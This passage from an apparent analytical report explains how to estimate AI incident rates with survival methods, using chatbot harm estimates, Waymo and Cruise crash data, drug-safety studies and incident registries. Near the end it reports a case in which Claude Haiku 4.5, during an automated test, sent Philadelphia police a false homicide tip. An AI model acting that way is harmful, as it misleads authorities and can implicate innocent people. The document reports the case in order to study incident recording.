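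The estimated number of relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the estimated number of harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations increased by about 70%, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues had medium confidence in the result. They ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Use rose and harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of the runs. Both rose in 9.8%, and in the rest at least one trend was too flat to classify.

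The fall in the harmful share comes almost entirely from OpenAI's evaluations. The 2024 estimate of harmful conversations is 60% of the estimate of relevant ones, regardless of the number of users. For 2025, user numbers affect only how much weight each month gets. OpenAI ran those evaluations on especially challenging conversations, so the true share of harmful replies in ordinary use was probably lower in both years. The estimated decline is more credible than the estimated share for either year, provided that other companies' chatbots improved at a similar pace.

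Incident records would have given a different answer. The researchers found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Dividing these counts by estimated exposure suggests that the risk per conversation doubled. But three of the twelve records describe safety tests, and three others are general accounts of the problem. The other six concern individual people, compared with two in 2024, and counting only those would mean no change in risk per conversation. These cases are also much rarer and more serious than an undesirable reply.

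The estimate can't rank one chatbot against another, because it uses ChatGPT's figures for all of them. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. The estimate also can't produce a time-to-incident curve, because that would require each user's history.

### Crashes per mile

Miles are a natural measure of exposure for robotaxis, but the federal filings don't include them. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have made or operate, or how far those vehicles travel. It therefore publishes crash counts without adjusting for exposure, and warns that a company may have more crashes simply because it drives more.

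The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, faced this gap when it studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 89 Waymo crashes, 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage. Waymo vehicles had 64 of the 89 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

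Crash counts alone don't show whether Zoox's crash rate is higher or lower than Waymo's driverless rate. Zoox's ten crashes would give the same rate as Waymo's if its vehicles had driven about 7.8 million miles, twice the rate if they had driven half that distance, and half the rate if they had driven double.

Waymo also publishes a comparison with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. This is the 82% reduction that Sataua reported in November 2026.

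To make the human figure comparable, Waymo limited it to passenger vehicles in the same counties and left out freeways, where Waymo had driven few miles. The 82% therefore doesn't cover the freeway driving that California stopped in November. Waymo also raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Location has the largest effect of the adjustments that can be measured with Waymo's data. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Suppose two robotaxi companies both match the human rate in each city, but one drives 90% of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco, while the other does the reverse. Their overall rates would be 2.43 and 6.23, even though neither drives more safely. Comparing each city separately, or giving both companies the same mix of cities, removes this difference.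 Streets within a city differ too, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas where its own cars drive most.

Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison understates the advantage of Waymo's cars if they do more of their driving then than people do, and overstates it if they do less. Waymo's cities also get very little snow, so the result may not hold in snowier places.

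Results for the same city can vary widely between studies. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reported 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', based on a small sample, while Waymo found 84% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's total also combines every version of its software and vehicles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to both make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. An analyst could treat each update as the end of observation for the old version and calculate a separate rate for the new one. Waymo points out that dividing the miles this way reduces statistical power, and that its mileage has grown so much that recent driving already dominates the total.

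## Do incident databases contain the systems that had no incident?

A system enters an incident database when someone reports an incident, so a system that has run for years without one doesn't appear. Waymo, by contrast, has records of every car it runs, including those that have never crashed. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on three public collections, the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, all of which document actual or potential harm.

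The Kaplan-Meier estimator needs the missing systems for its at-risk counts, n. An incident database supplies only the incidents, d.

Suppose a company puts ten delivery robots into service on 1 December 2025, and by the freeze date of 1 December 2026 three of them have had incidents, in months 2, 5 and 9. An analyst with the company's fleet list can include all ten robots, with the seven that had no incident right-censored at 12 months, and the curve falls to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An analyst with only an incident database has just the three robots that had incidents. The number at risk is 3, then 2, then 1, so the curve falls to 0.67, 0.33 and 0. It would reach zero for any product, however safe, because every unit in the data had an incident.

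### Truncation and censoring

The seven missing robots are an example of right truncation, in which a unit enters the data only if its incident happened before the analyst collected them. Following one of the seven through time shows how this differs from right-censoring:

1. On 1 December 2025 the robot enters service. The fleet list gains a row and the database gains nothing.
2. On the freeze date the robot is still running without an incident. The fleet list gives its time as "more than 12 months", which is right-censoring. The database still has nothing.
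3. On 1 February 2027 the robot hits a cyclist. A new copy of the database would include it, with a time to incident of 14 months.

The data include a censored robot's 12 months of incident-free service but nothing about robots that were truncated, and the analyst can't tell how many truncated robots there are.

The time from a system's deployment to the freeze date is its truncation time, τ. No recorded time to incident can be longer than this. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in this group only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. The later patients would therefore seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed.

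### Two equally safe classes

New AI products can look dangerous for the same reason. Suppose two classes of system both have a constant hazard of 0.01 per month, so the true median time to incident in both is ln 2/0.01, or 69.3 months. All the systems in the older class entered service 36 months before the freeze date, and all those in the newer class entered service 12 months before it.

The database contains only systems with T ≤ τ. Among these, the share with an incident by month t is

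P(T ≤ t | T ≤ τ) = (1 − exp(−0.01t))/(1 − exp(−0.01τ))

Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the median among recorded cases:

t = −ln[(1 + exp(−0.01τ))/2]/0.01

For the older class, exp(−0.36) is 0.698, so the median time to incident is −ln(0.849)/0.01, or 16.4 months. For the newer class, exp(−0.12) is 0.887, so the median is −ln(0.943)/0.01, or 5.8 months.

| | Older class | Newer class |
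|---|---|---|
| True hazard per month | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| True median, months | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Share with an incident by the freeze date | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Median among recorded cases, months | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| Hazard estimated from recorded cases alone | 0.059 | 0.170 |

The last row is one divided by the average recorded time, the usual estimate of a constant hazard when there is no censoring. This estimate is far too high for both classes, and nearly three times as high for the newer class as for the older. A Kaplan-Meier plot of the recorded cases would be just as misleading. At month 12, it would put the proportion of systems without an incident at 0.63 for the older class and zero for the newer, when the true figure for both is 0.89.

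Products usually enter service gradually, so the growth rate of deployments also affects the recorded times. With the same hazard of 0.01 and a steady stream of deployments over 36 months, the median recorded time would be 9.7 months. If the number of new deployments doubled every six months, the median would be 5.1 months, because most of the systems would be recent. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* describes the same effect in epidemiology, where truncation shortens observed delays most while an epidemic is growing.

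### The same problem in drug safety

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Nobody files a report when a patient takes a drug without harm, so these databases are truncated in the same way as AI incident databases.

Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, measured the cost of ignoring this. They compared two ways of fitting a distribution to the reported times. The naive way treats the reports as an ordinary sample and maximises the product of the densities f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the time from the start of treatment to the side effect. The corrected way maximises

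∏ f(xᵢ)/F(tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time from the start of treatment to the analysis, and F(tᵢ) is the probability that the side effect occurs within that time. Dividing by F(tᵢ) accounts for the absence of side effects that occur after the analysis.

The researchers simulated times to the side effect from three families of distribution, which together allow constant, rising and falling hazards. They drew truncation times uniformly between zero and an upper limit, and kept only the cases in which the side effect came before the truncation time, until they had 100 or 500. They chose the upper limit so that 25%, 50% or 80% of all side effects would occur before it, and ran each setting 1,000 times.

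With a true constant rate of 0.05, 500 reports and the 25% limit, the naive estimate was too high by 0.498 on average, about ten times the true rate. The corrected estimate was too high by 0.007. At the 80% limit, the naive estimate was still more than double the true rate. Larger samples didn't reduce the naive error, which was also 0.498 at the 25% limit with 100 reports. The correction's fitting procedure failed more often with small samples. At the 25% limit, it failed in 224 of the 1,000 runs with 100 reports and in 79 of those with 500.

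Leroy and colleagues then applied both methods to 64 French cases of lymphoma in patients who had taken anti-TNF drugs, which treat rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. With a Weibull distribution, whose hazard can rise or fall over time, the average time to lymphoma was 135 weeks by the naive method and 193 weeks after correction. With a constant hazard, the corrected average was 581 weeks. A third distribution gave 567 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 1.8 trillion weeks. The Weibull curve fitted the observed cases best, but we can't tell from those cases which curve is right beyond the observed period.

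Yu, Hou and Xu (2026), in *A multi-database pharmacovigilance study reveals distinctive immunosuppressive and opportunistic infection disproportionality signals*, studied side-effect reports about two drugs for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The databases hold no follow-up time for patients without a side effect, so the researchers concluded that right-censoring "cannot be defined" and that Kaplan-Meier methods are "not directly applicable". They called their onset times descriptive, but in the abstract they presented a fall in the median time to one blood disorder, from 34 days with one drug to 23 days with both, as a sign that the combination altered the timing. Each median comes from 13 reports, and the researchers did not correct for truncation.

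*Mavacamten and Systolic Dysfunction in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* (De Oliveira, Lima and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the two-class example. The researchers fitted separate Weibull curves to reports of heart failure and related problems in patients who started the heart drug mavacamten at different times. The scale of the curve, the time by which about 63% of the modelled events have occurred, was 336 days for the 47 patients who started in 2022 or 2023 and 239 days for the 87 who started later. The researchers attribute the gap to truncation. The observed medians hardly differed, though, at 164 and 158 days, so this is weak evidence of a large effect.

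Practice in drug safety is still uneven. *Atrial fibrillation signals associated with overactive bladder drugs across JADER and FAERS* presents Kaplan-Meier curves of side-effect reports only as illustrations. *Spectrum of psychiatric adverse reactions to cyclin‐dependent kinases 4/6 inhibitors* cites the truncation problem and limits its analysis to the first 365 days of treatment. That solves the problem only if every patient started treatment at least 365 days before the data end. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used each patient's observable interval up to the database cutoff in a study of seven cancer drugs. An international group, RETAICS-PV, is developing the first reporting recommendations for studies of this kind.

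### What a correction can recover

An analyst can correct for truncation by running the Kaplan-Meier calculation backwards in time, without assuming a particular distribution. Statisticians developed such methods during the AIDS epidemic, when they could identify people infected by a blood transfusion only after those people fell ill.

The calculation starts with the longest recorded time and works down. At each incident time v, the analyst counts the incidents that had happened by v on systems deployed at least v months before the freeze date. If there are N of these and one happened at v, the estimated share that came earlier is 1 − 1/N. Multiplying these factors gives the corrected distribution. Here is the calculation for six recorded incidents:

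| Month of incident, v | Months from deployment to freeze date | N | 1 − 1/N | Corrected share before v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 14 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, N excludes the two systems deployed five and six months before the freeze date, which could not have had a recorded incident at month 10. Four of the six recorded incidents (67%) happened before month 8, but the corrected share is 50%.

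That 50% is a share of the incidents that happen within 18 months of deployment, the longest period in the data. It isn't a share of systems. Suppose 30% of product A's installations have an incident within 18 months and only 3% of product B's do, but the incidents have the same spread of times. The recorded times then have the same distribution for both products, because

P(T ≤ t | T ≤ τ) = F(t)/F(τ)

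and multiplying F by any constant changes the top and bottom equally. Right-censoring is less damaging, as Seaman and colleagues point out, since it hides only the part of the curve after observation stops. Truncation hides the height of the whole curve.

A formula such as the Weibull can fill the gap only by extrapolating. Seaman and colleagues applied two formulas, each fitted in four ways, to 304 people who had died with COVID-19. Of these people, 2% had survived for more than 30 days after their symptoms began. Estimates of that share among everyone who would eventually die ranged from 21% to 88%. The two formulas' results were much closer for the period that the data covered.

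Comparing products by their corrected times would also require thousands of incidents. If one product has a hazard of 0.02 per month and another 0.001, and the analyst uses only incidents from the first 12 months of each system's service, the median recorded times are 5.6 and 6.0 months. They differ by only about ten days because incidents at a low constant rate are spread almost evenly over any short period. The analyst would need about 3,600 recorded incidents for each product to have an 80% chance of detecting this twentyfold difference in hazard. With proper at-risk sets, about 65 incidents in total are enough to detect a twofold difference.

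If one product's hazard is a constant multiple of the other's, an analyst can in principle estimate that multiple from truncated data. Seaman and colleagues report that the statisticians who proposed this method advise against using it for a single comparison, because the estimate is very imprecise.

Even these limited corrections need a deployment date for every recorded incident, and AI incident databases have no field for one. The incidents for which an analyst can find a date may not be typical. *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections* (Dai, Li and Xiao, 2026), a study of antibiotic side effects, had usable dates for 45.9% of its 9,072 cases. The outcome was serious in 64.6% of these cases and in 51.6% of the rest.

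### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

The Agent Incident Registry catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, from 2022 to 5 September 2026, involving AI agents and other systems that act with some autonomy. It is not a list of deployed agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues built it by searching 17 kinds of source and merging duplicates (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). They declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

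The registry samples public disclosures rather than deployed systems or agent runs, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Its authors state that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy", and they rule out using the registry to rank vendors.

The registry's figures show how much the choice of sources can affect a result. In 336 records, a generative AI system acted and either caused real harm or was shown to be capable of it. Harm occurred in 81 of them (24%). One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved actual harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

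Comparisons between types of agent are even less reliable. Actual harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. The remaining records cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. Harm occurred in 6 of the 7 about assistants and 30 of the 33 about fully autonomous systems.

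### Joining incidents to a list of deployments

To correct for truncation, the analyst starts from a list of systems compiled without regard to whether they had incidents. The analyst then looks up each system in the incident database and treats any system without a match as right-censored on the freeze date or the day it left service.

Suppose each class in the earlier example has 1,000 systems. The database holds 302 incidents for the older class and 113 for the newer one, and the list adds the 698 older and 887 newer systems that had no incident. With these systems included, both curves are at 0.89 at month 12, and dividing incidents by total months at risk gives a hazard of 0.01 per month for each class.

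A few lists of this kind exist for AI. California's mileage filings identify individual test vehicles. The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in a national register. Published survival curves already use the US list of authorised AI medical devices. Apart from the vehicle filings, these lists generally describe products or uses, so one entry may cover thousands of installations. None covers the whole market for chatbots or coding agents.

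A list made for another purpose can leave out the most important systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies tell investors, and covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator. So it excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Companies that deploy AI systems have better lists of those systems than incident databases do. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with deploying organisations and their audit data as the most direct way to obtain denominators. Outsiders usually can't check such data because developers' internal incident records are closed to them, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

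The date a register opened also matters. If it opened in January 2026 and includes a system that has run since January 2024, the analyst should count that system as at risk only from month 24, an adjustment called delayed entry. Systems withdrawn before the register opened could not be on it, so counting the earlier months would add time only from systems that survived until it opened.

Even a complete list of deployed systems would not reveal incidents that nobody reported. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, show that dividing the number of reports by the number of people exposed normally gives only a lower limit on the risk. Their example is Pandemrix, a flu vaccine linked to the sleep disorder narcolepsy. By mid-August 2010, Finland had one report among 688,566 vaccinated children and adolescents, while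 an epidemiological study found 46 cases. In Sweden, the lower limit was about one thirty-fourth of the measured risk.

### Matching errors

Joining two sources also introduces errors. If the analyst fails to link an incident to the right system's entry, that system counts as incident-free. Such failures are likely for AI, since editors tag a general class of system when they can't identify the product.

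Missed links distort a comparison when they are more common for one product. Suppose products A and B each have 1,000 installations and 113 incidents in their first year. The analyst links 90% of A's incidents but only 60% of B's, because news reports name A more often. A then appears to have 102 incidents and B 68. A test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.006, although the two products are equally safe.

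False links matter most when incidents are rare. If two of 1,000 installations had incidents and the analyst wrongly attaches incidents to ten others, the product's incident rate appears six times as high as it is. Duplicate entries lower the apparent rate, because each adds an incident-free system that doesn't exist.

Some incidents will involve systems that are missing from the list. The analyst can safely drop these incidents if the goal is to describe only listed systems. Adding their systems to the list would bring truncation back, because unlisted systems would then enter the data only if they had an incident.

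An analyst can trace a random sample of each product's incidents by hand to estimate the share that were linked. If the sample showed shares of 90% for A and 60% for B, dividing the linked counts by those shares would again give 113 incidents for each product.

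## When does the end of a deployment bias the curve?

Even with a complete list of deployments, the analyst still needs to find out when and why each system left service. When a system leaves, the Kaplan-Meier estimator shares its weight among the systems still under observation. The curve is therefore too high if the departing systems were more prone to incidents than the rest, and too low if they were less prone, a problem statisticians call informative censoring.

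Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how large the error can be. They imagined five equal groups with hazards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and censoring that removed about two thirds of all units before their event. When the riskiest groups also had the highest censoring rates, the Kaplan-Meier curve stood at 0.56 when the true share of units still event-free was 0.50, and at 0.31 when it was 0.20. When the riskiest groups had the lowest censoring rates, the curve stood at 0.44 and 0.09 for the same true shares. Across their examples, the error was noticeable only if censoring was heavy and strongly linked to risk. A product that many customers cancel because of complaints would meet both conditions.

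### Six ways for observation to end

| How observation ends | Is independent censoring plausible? | Likely error in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze date | Yes, if newer and older deployments have the same risk | Too high if newer deployments are riskier |
| Replacement by a new version | Yes, if all units change over on a schedule | Too high if troubled units change first |
| Commercial closure | Yes, if the reason has nothing to do with safety | Too high if harm led to the closure; too low if light users left first |
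| Withdrawal after warning signs | No | Too high |
| Suspension by a regulator | Rarely | Too high if the curve pools several companies |
| Silent abandonment | The question doesn't arise, because nobody knows the unit has left | Too high |

Withdrawing a system after warning signs is like preventive maintenance in engineering. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, calls independence between maintenance and failure times "clearly unreasonable", because a maintenance crew probably knows something about a component's condition and services it to avoid a failure. A hospital that switches off a diagnostic tool after several odd readings is doing the same. The tool's record shows no incident, although it may have been weeks away from one.

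With silent abandonment, the analyst does not censor the unit when use ends. Suppose a hospital stops using a tool in month 5, but the supplier's list still shows it as active when the analyst freezes the data at month 24. The tool then stays in the at-risk set for 19 months in which it could not have had an incident.

The analyst can instead censor each unit on the last date when an invoice, a log-in or an inspection confirmed that it was running. Incident reports can't count as confirmation. If they did, units with incidents would be followed until the day of the incident while the others were censored early, and the curve would be too low.

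### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the robotaxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and travelled about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. The next day Cruise showed DMV officials a video that ended when the robotaxi first stopped.

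On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds, including findings that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its robotaxis nationwide.

Nearly all of these cars left service because of an incident involving one car. In a curve for Cruise alone, this has much the same effect as an early freeze date. The cars leave together, so their weight can't shift to remaining Cruise cars, and the curve ends. If anything, the estimated rate will be too high, because the record stops just after something has gone wrong. If a regulator always stopped a fleet at its fifth incident, dividing incidents by miles would overstate a constant rate by 25% on average.

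A curve for robotaxis as a class has the opposite problem. Suppose two fleets are the same size, one with a hazard of 0.04 per month and the other with 0.01, and a regulator suspends the riskier one after 12 months. At month 24 the pooled Kaplan-Meier curve is at 0.67. If both fleets had kept running, 0.58 of the cars would have had no incident by then.

The DMV left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force. Miles driven under that permit can't extend the driverless curve, because the safety driver could take over before a crash.

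Waymo withdrew its cars from only part of its service. After the DMV barred them from driverless freeway driving in California on 11 November 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Sataua reported. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

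How to treat the pause depends on which incidents the curve counts. If it counts all of them, the cars stay in the at-risk set, but from November their hazard reflects only city driving. Comparing that hazard with a rival's would be unfair if the rival's cars still used freeways.

If the curve counts only freeway incidents, the cars leave the at-risk set while they are off freeways. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and brought them back gradually from late July. Keeping the cars in the at-risk set during that gap would make their freeway driving look safer than it was. Measuring time in freeway miles avoids this mistake, because the cars add no freeway miles during a pause. The pauses are still not independent of risk, because both followed a run of incidents.

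### Does a software update start a new unit?

Waymo's cars also changed during the year. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 of them after cars entered closed construction zones in more than a dozen incidents. This led to a software update as well as the freeway pause (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). By 30 November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall that only updates software doesn't end a deployment, so an analyst shouldn't censor a unit just because an incident record mentions a recall.

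Suppose a robotaxi has an incident in month 4, receives an update in month 6 and has another incident in month 9. If the car counts as one unit throughout, its time to incident is four months and the curve leaves out everything after that. If the update starts a new unit, the old version has a time to incident of four months and the new version has one of three months. An insurer that covers the service through all its updates may want the first curve, but a buyer choosing between products on sale today needs the second.

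If the clock restarts with each new version, no version's curve can run longer than that version was in use. A product with monthly updates would have a series of one-month curves. The curves also wouldn't show how risk changes with the age of the installation, for example as sensors wear. The analyst can instead keep the original clock and move the car from the old version's at-risk set to the new version's at month 6. The car then enters the new version's curve at month 6 instead of month 0, which is called delayed entry.

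An update that reaches every car on the same day ends the old version's record for safer and riskier cars alike. But if the supplier first updates the installations with the most problems, those left on the old version have fewer problems, and the old version's curve will be too high. The analyst also cannot assume that the new version is safer. Waymo took corrective action after the May restriction, but the DMV found that its cars continued to enter active construction zones.

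### Two questions about withdrawal

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. Permanent withdrawal from service is a competing event for an AI incident, just as a patient's death is for the failure of a hip implant. An analyst can aim to estimate either the risk of an incident if no system were withdrawn, or the share of systems that will have an incident before they leave service.

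Suppose systems in service have an incident hazard of 0.02 per month and a withdrawal hazard of 0.03 per month. If withdrawal is independent of the risk of an incident, treating it as censoring answers the question about a world without withdrawals. At 24 months, one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate approaches

1 − exp(−0.02 × 24) = 0.381

The share that will in fact have an incident is called the cumulative incidence. Systems leave service or have an incident at a combined rate of 0.05 per month, and two fifths of these events are incidents:

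(0.02/0.05) × [1 − exp(−0.05 × 24)] = 0.280

By month 24, 28.0% of systems have had an incident, 41.9% have left service without one, and 30.1% are still running without one. The 38.1% is higher than the 28.0% because it includes incidents that the withdrawn systems would have had if they had stayed in service.

The usual estimator of cumulative incidence, named after the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen, is

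F̂(t) = ∑ Ĝ(tⱼ−) × dⱼ/nⱼ, over all incident times tⱼ up to t

Here Ĝ(tⱼ−) is the estimated share of units that have had neither an incident nor a withdrawal before tⱼ. Each term is the share of the original units that have an incident at tⱼ.

The 38.1% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that intends to keep a tool for two years. An insurer that covers 1,000 new installations for two years or until withdrawal, whichever comes first, should expect about 280 first incidents. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends that drug researchers account for competing events when they are at least as common as the event of interest or affect more than 10% of patients. Both conditions hold here.

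Silent abandonment can lead an analyst to answer the wrong question by accident. If nobody had recorded the withdrawals in this example, all the abandoned systems would have stayed in the at-risk set, and one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate would have been 28.0% instead of 38.1%.

Cumulative incidence can also reverse a comparison. A second product with an incident hazard of 0.03 and a withdrawal hazard of 0.10 would have a cumulative incidence of only 22.1% at 24 months. Its incident hazard is 1.5 times the first product's, but most copies leave service before they have an incident. Young and colleagues call this kind of difference a total effect, because it includes whatever a product changes through the competing event. A regulator may want to measure this if the supplier prevents harm by promptly withdrawing faulty copies. But cumulative incidence also falls when customers abandon a product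 because it is useless.

### Why the records can't reveal the answer

The 38.1% figure depends on independent censoring. The risk without withdrawals is 28.0% if none of the withdrawn systems would have had an incident by month 24, and 69.9% if each was about to have one when it was withdrawn. The records would show the same incidents and withdrawals on the same dates in both cases, so they can't show which is closer to the truth.

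Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. At every age, the records give the rate of incidents and the rate of withdrawals among systems still in service. Two independent processes with those same rates, one producing incidents and the other withdrawals, would reproduce the observed pattern exactly, whatever the true link between incidents and withdrawals. This holds even if the analyst knows the observed rates perfectly, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help.

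Tsiatis used an example with two linked causes of death to show how assuming independence can mislead. If only the first cause acted, with a constant hazard of 0.1, the share surviving to age 4 would be exp(−0.4), or 0.67. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would calculate 0.57 if the link between them were weak and 0.30 if it were stronger.

### Bounds, weights and assumed hazards

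The most cautious response is to calculate the lowest and highest risk of an incident by time t that the records allow. The analyst gets the lower bound by assuming that no withdrawn unit would have had an incident by then, and the upper bound by assuming that every withdrawn unit would have had one immediately after withdrawal.

In the earlier example, product A had eight installations, with incidents at months 3, 6 and 11. Suppose hospitals withdrew the two last seen at months 5 and 9, and the other three were still running at the freeze date. If neither had been withdrawn, between three and five of the eight would have had an incident by month 11, so the true incident-free share lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.547. For product B, with four incidents by month 11 and one withdrawal at month 8, the bounds are 0.375 and 0.500. The ranges overlap, so the bounds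 alone can't show which product is safer.

An extra assumption can narrow the range. In the example with hazards of 0.02 and 0.03, Lindqvist shows that if the hazard without withdrawals would be constant, it must be at least 0.02 and less than 0.05. It can't be lower than 0.02 because just after deployment nobody has withdrawn any system yet, so the observed rate is the true one. Assuming independence gives exactly 0.02, the most optimistic value in the range.

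Weighting by the probability of remaining observed uses information about the units. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths in hospital, describes 100 patients, 80 of whom go home before day 30. Each of the 20 who remain gets a weight of 5, so they represent all 100. Equal weights wouldn't change the estimated hazard, because they multiply the deaths and the patients at risk by the same factor. The method helps when the weights differ between kinds of patient.

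Suppose 40 of 100 installations of an AI tool have drawn complaints. None of the 100 has an incident in the first six months, but customers withdraw 30 of the 40 with complaints and 6 of the other 60. In month 7, incidents occur at 2 of the 10 remaining installations with complaints and at 1 of the 54 without. The unweighted hazard is 3/64, or 0.047. If each remaining installation with complaints has a weight of 40/10 and each of the others has a weight of 60/54, there are 9.1 weighted incidents among 100 weighted installations, so the weighted hazard is 0.091.

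This weighting works only if some installations with complaints remain and they resemble the withdrawn ones. If customers had withdrawn all 40, there would be none left to weight. The same is true of Cruise after its suspension. If very few remain, their weights become extreme and one incident can dominate the result.

The analyst can also choose how risky the withdrawn units would have been and see how the curve changes. Slud and Rubinstein adapted the Kaplan-Meier formula so that each censored unit continues with a chosen multiple of the hazard among units still under observation. For the two products at month 11, the estimated incident-free shares are:

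| Hazard of withdrawn units relative to the rest | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Half | 0.580 | 0.482 |
| Equal (Kaplan-Meier) | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| Double | 0.504 | 0.450 |
| Immediate incident | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A stays ahead as long as each product's multiple is between one half and two. If B's censoring is independent, A's lead would disappear only if its withdrawn installations had at least about 3.4 times the hazard of the rest. These figures leave out sampling error, which is much larger with only eight installations of each product.

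The gain in precision was similar in Slud and Rubinstein's study of 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lungs. They treated heart attacks as the event and the other deaths as censoring. At 51 months, the worst-case bounds were 0.17 and 0.43, and assuming a multiple between one half and two narrowed them to 0.26 and 0.36.

For larger comparisons, Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, simulate each censored unit's missing event time many times, using a hazard that the analyst has raised or lowered, and combine the results. Law and Jackson (2015), in *Time-to-event studies*, note that the change need not apply to every censored unit. An analyst of AI systems could therefore raise the hazard for installations that customers withdrew after complaints and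 leave it unchanged for those still running at the freeze date. This requires knowing why each deployment ended, but neither the incident databases nor the vehicle filings have a field for this.

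## Does the curve measure incidents or reports of incidents?

An analyst who knows when and why every deployment ended can still be missing incidents. If nobody records an incident, the system stays in the at-risk set as though nothing had happened. The curve therefore shows the time to the first recorded incident, which may come long after the first actual one. The gap depends on the recording probability, the chance that an incident ends up in the database.

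### Six filters between an incident and its record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. A case from July 2026 shows how they work. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July.

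1. Detection: someone has to be able to notice the harm. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that an AI system was responsible. The message read like one from a human witness who had seen somebody near the scene.
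3. Recording: a record has to exist and survive. Anthropic still had the text of the message months later.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it. Anthropic published an account on 9 October.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. National news coverage makes that much more likely.
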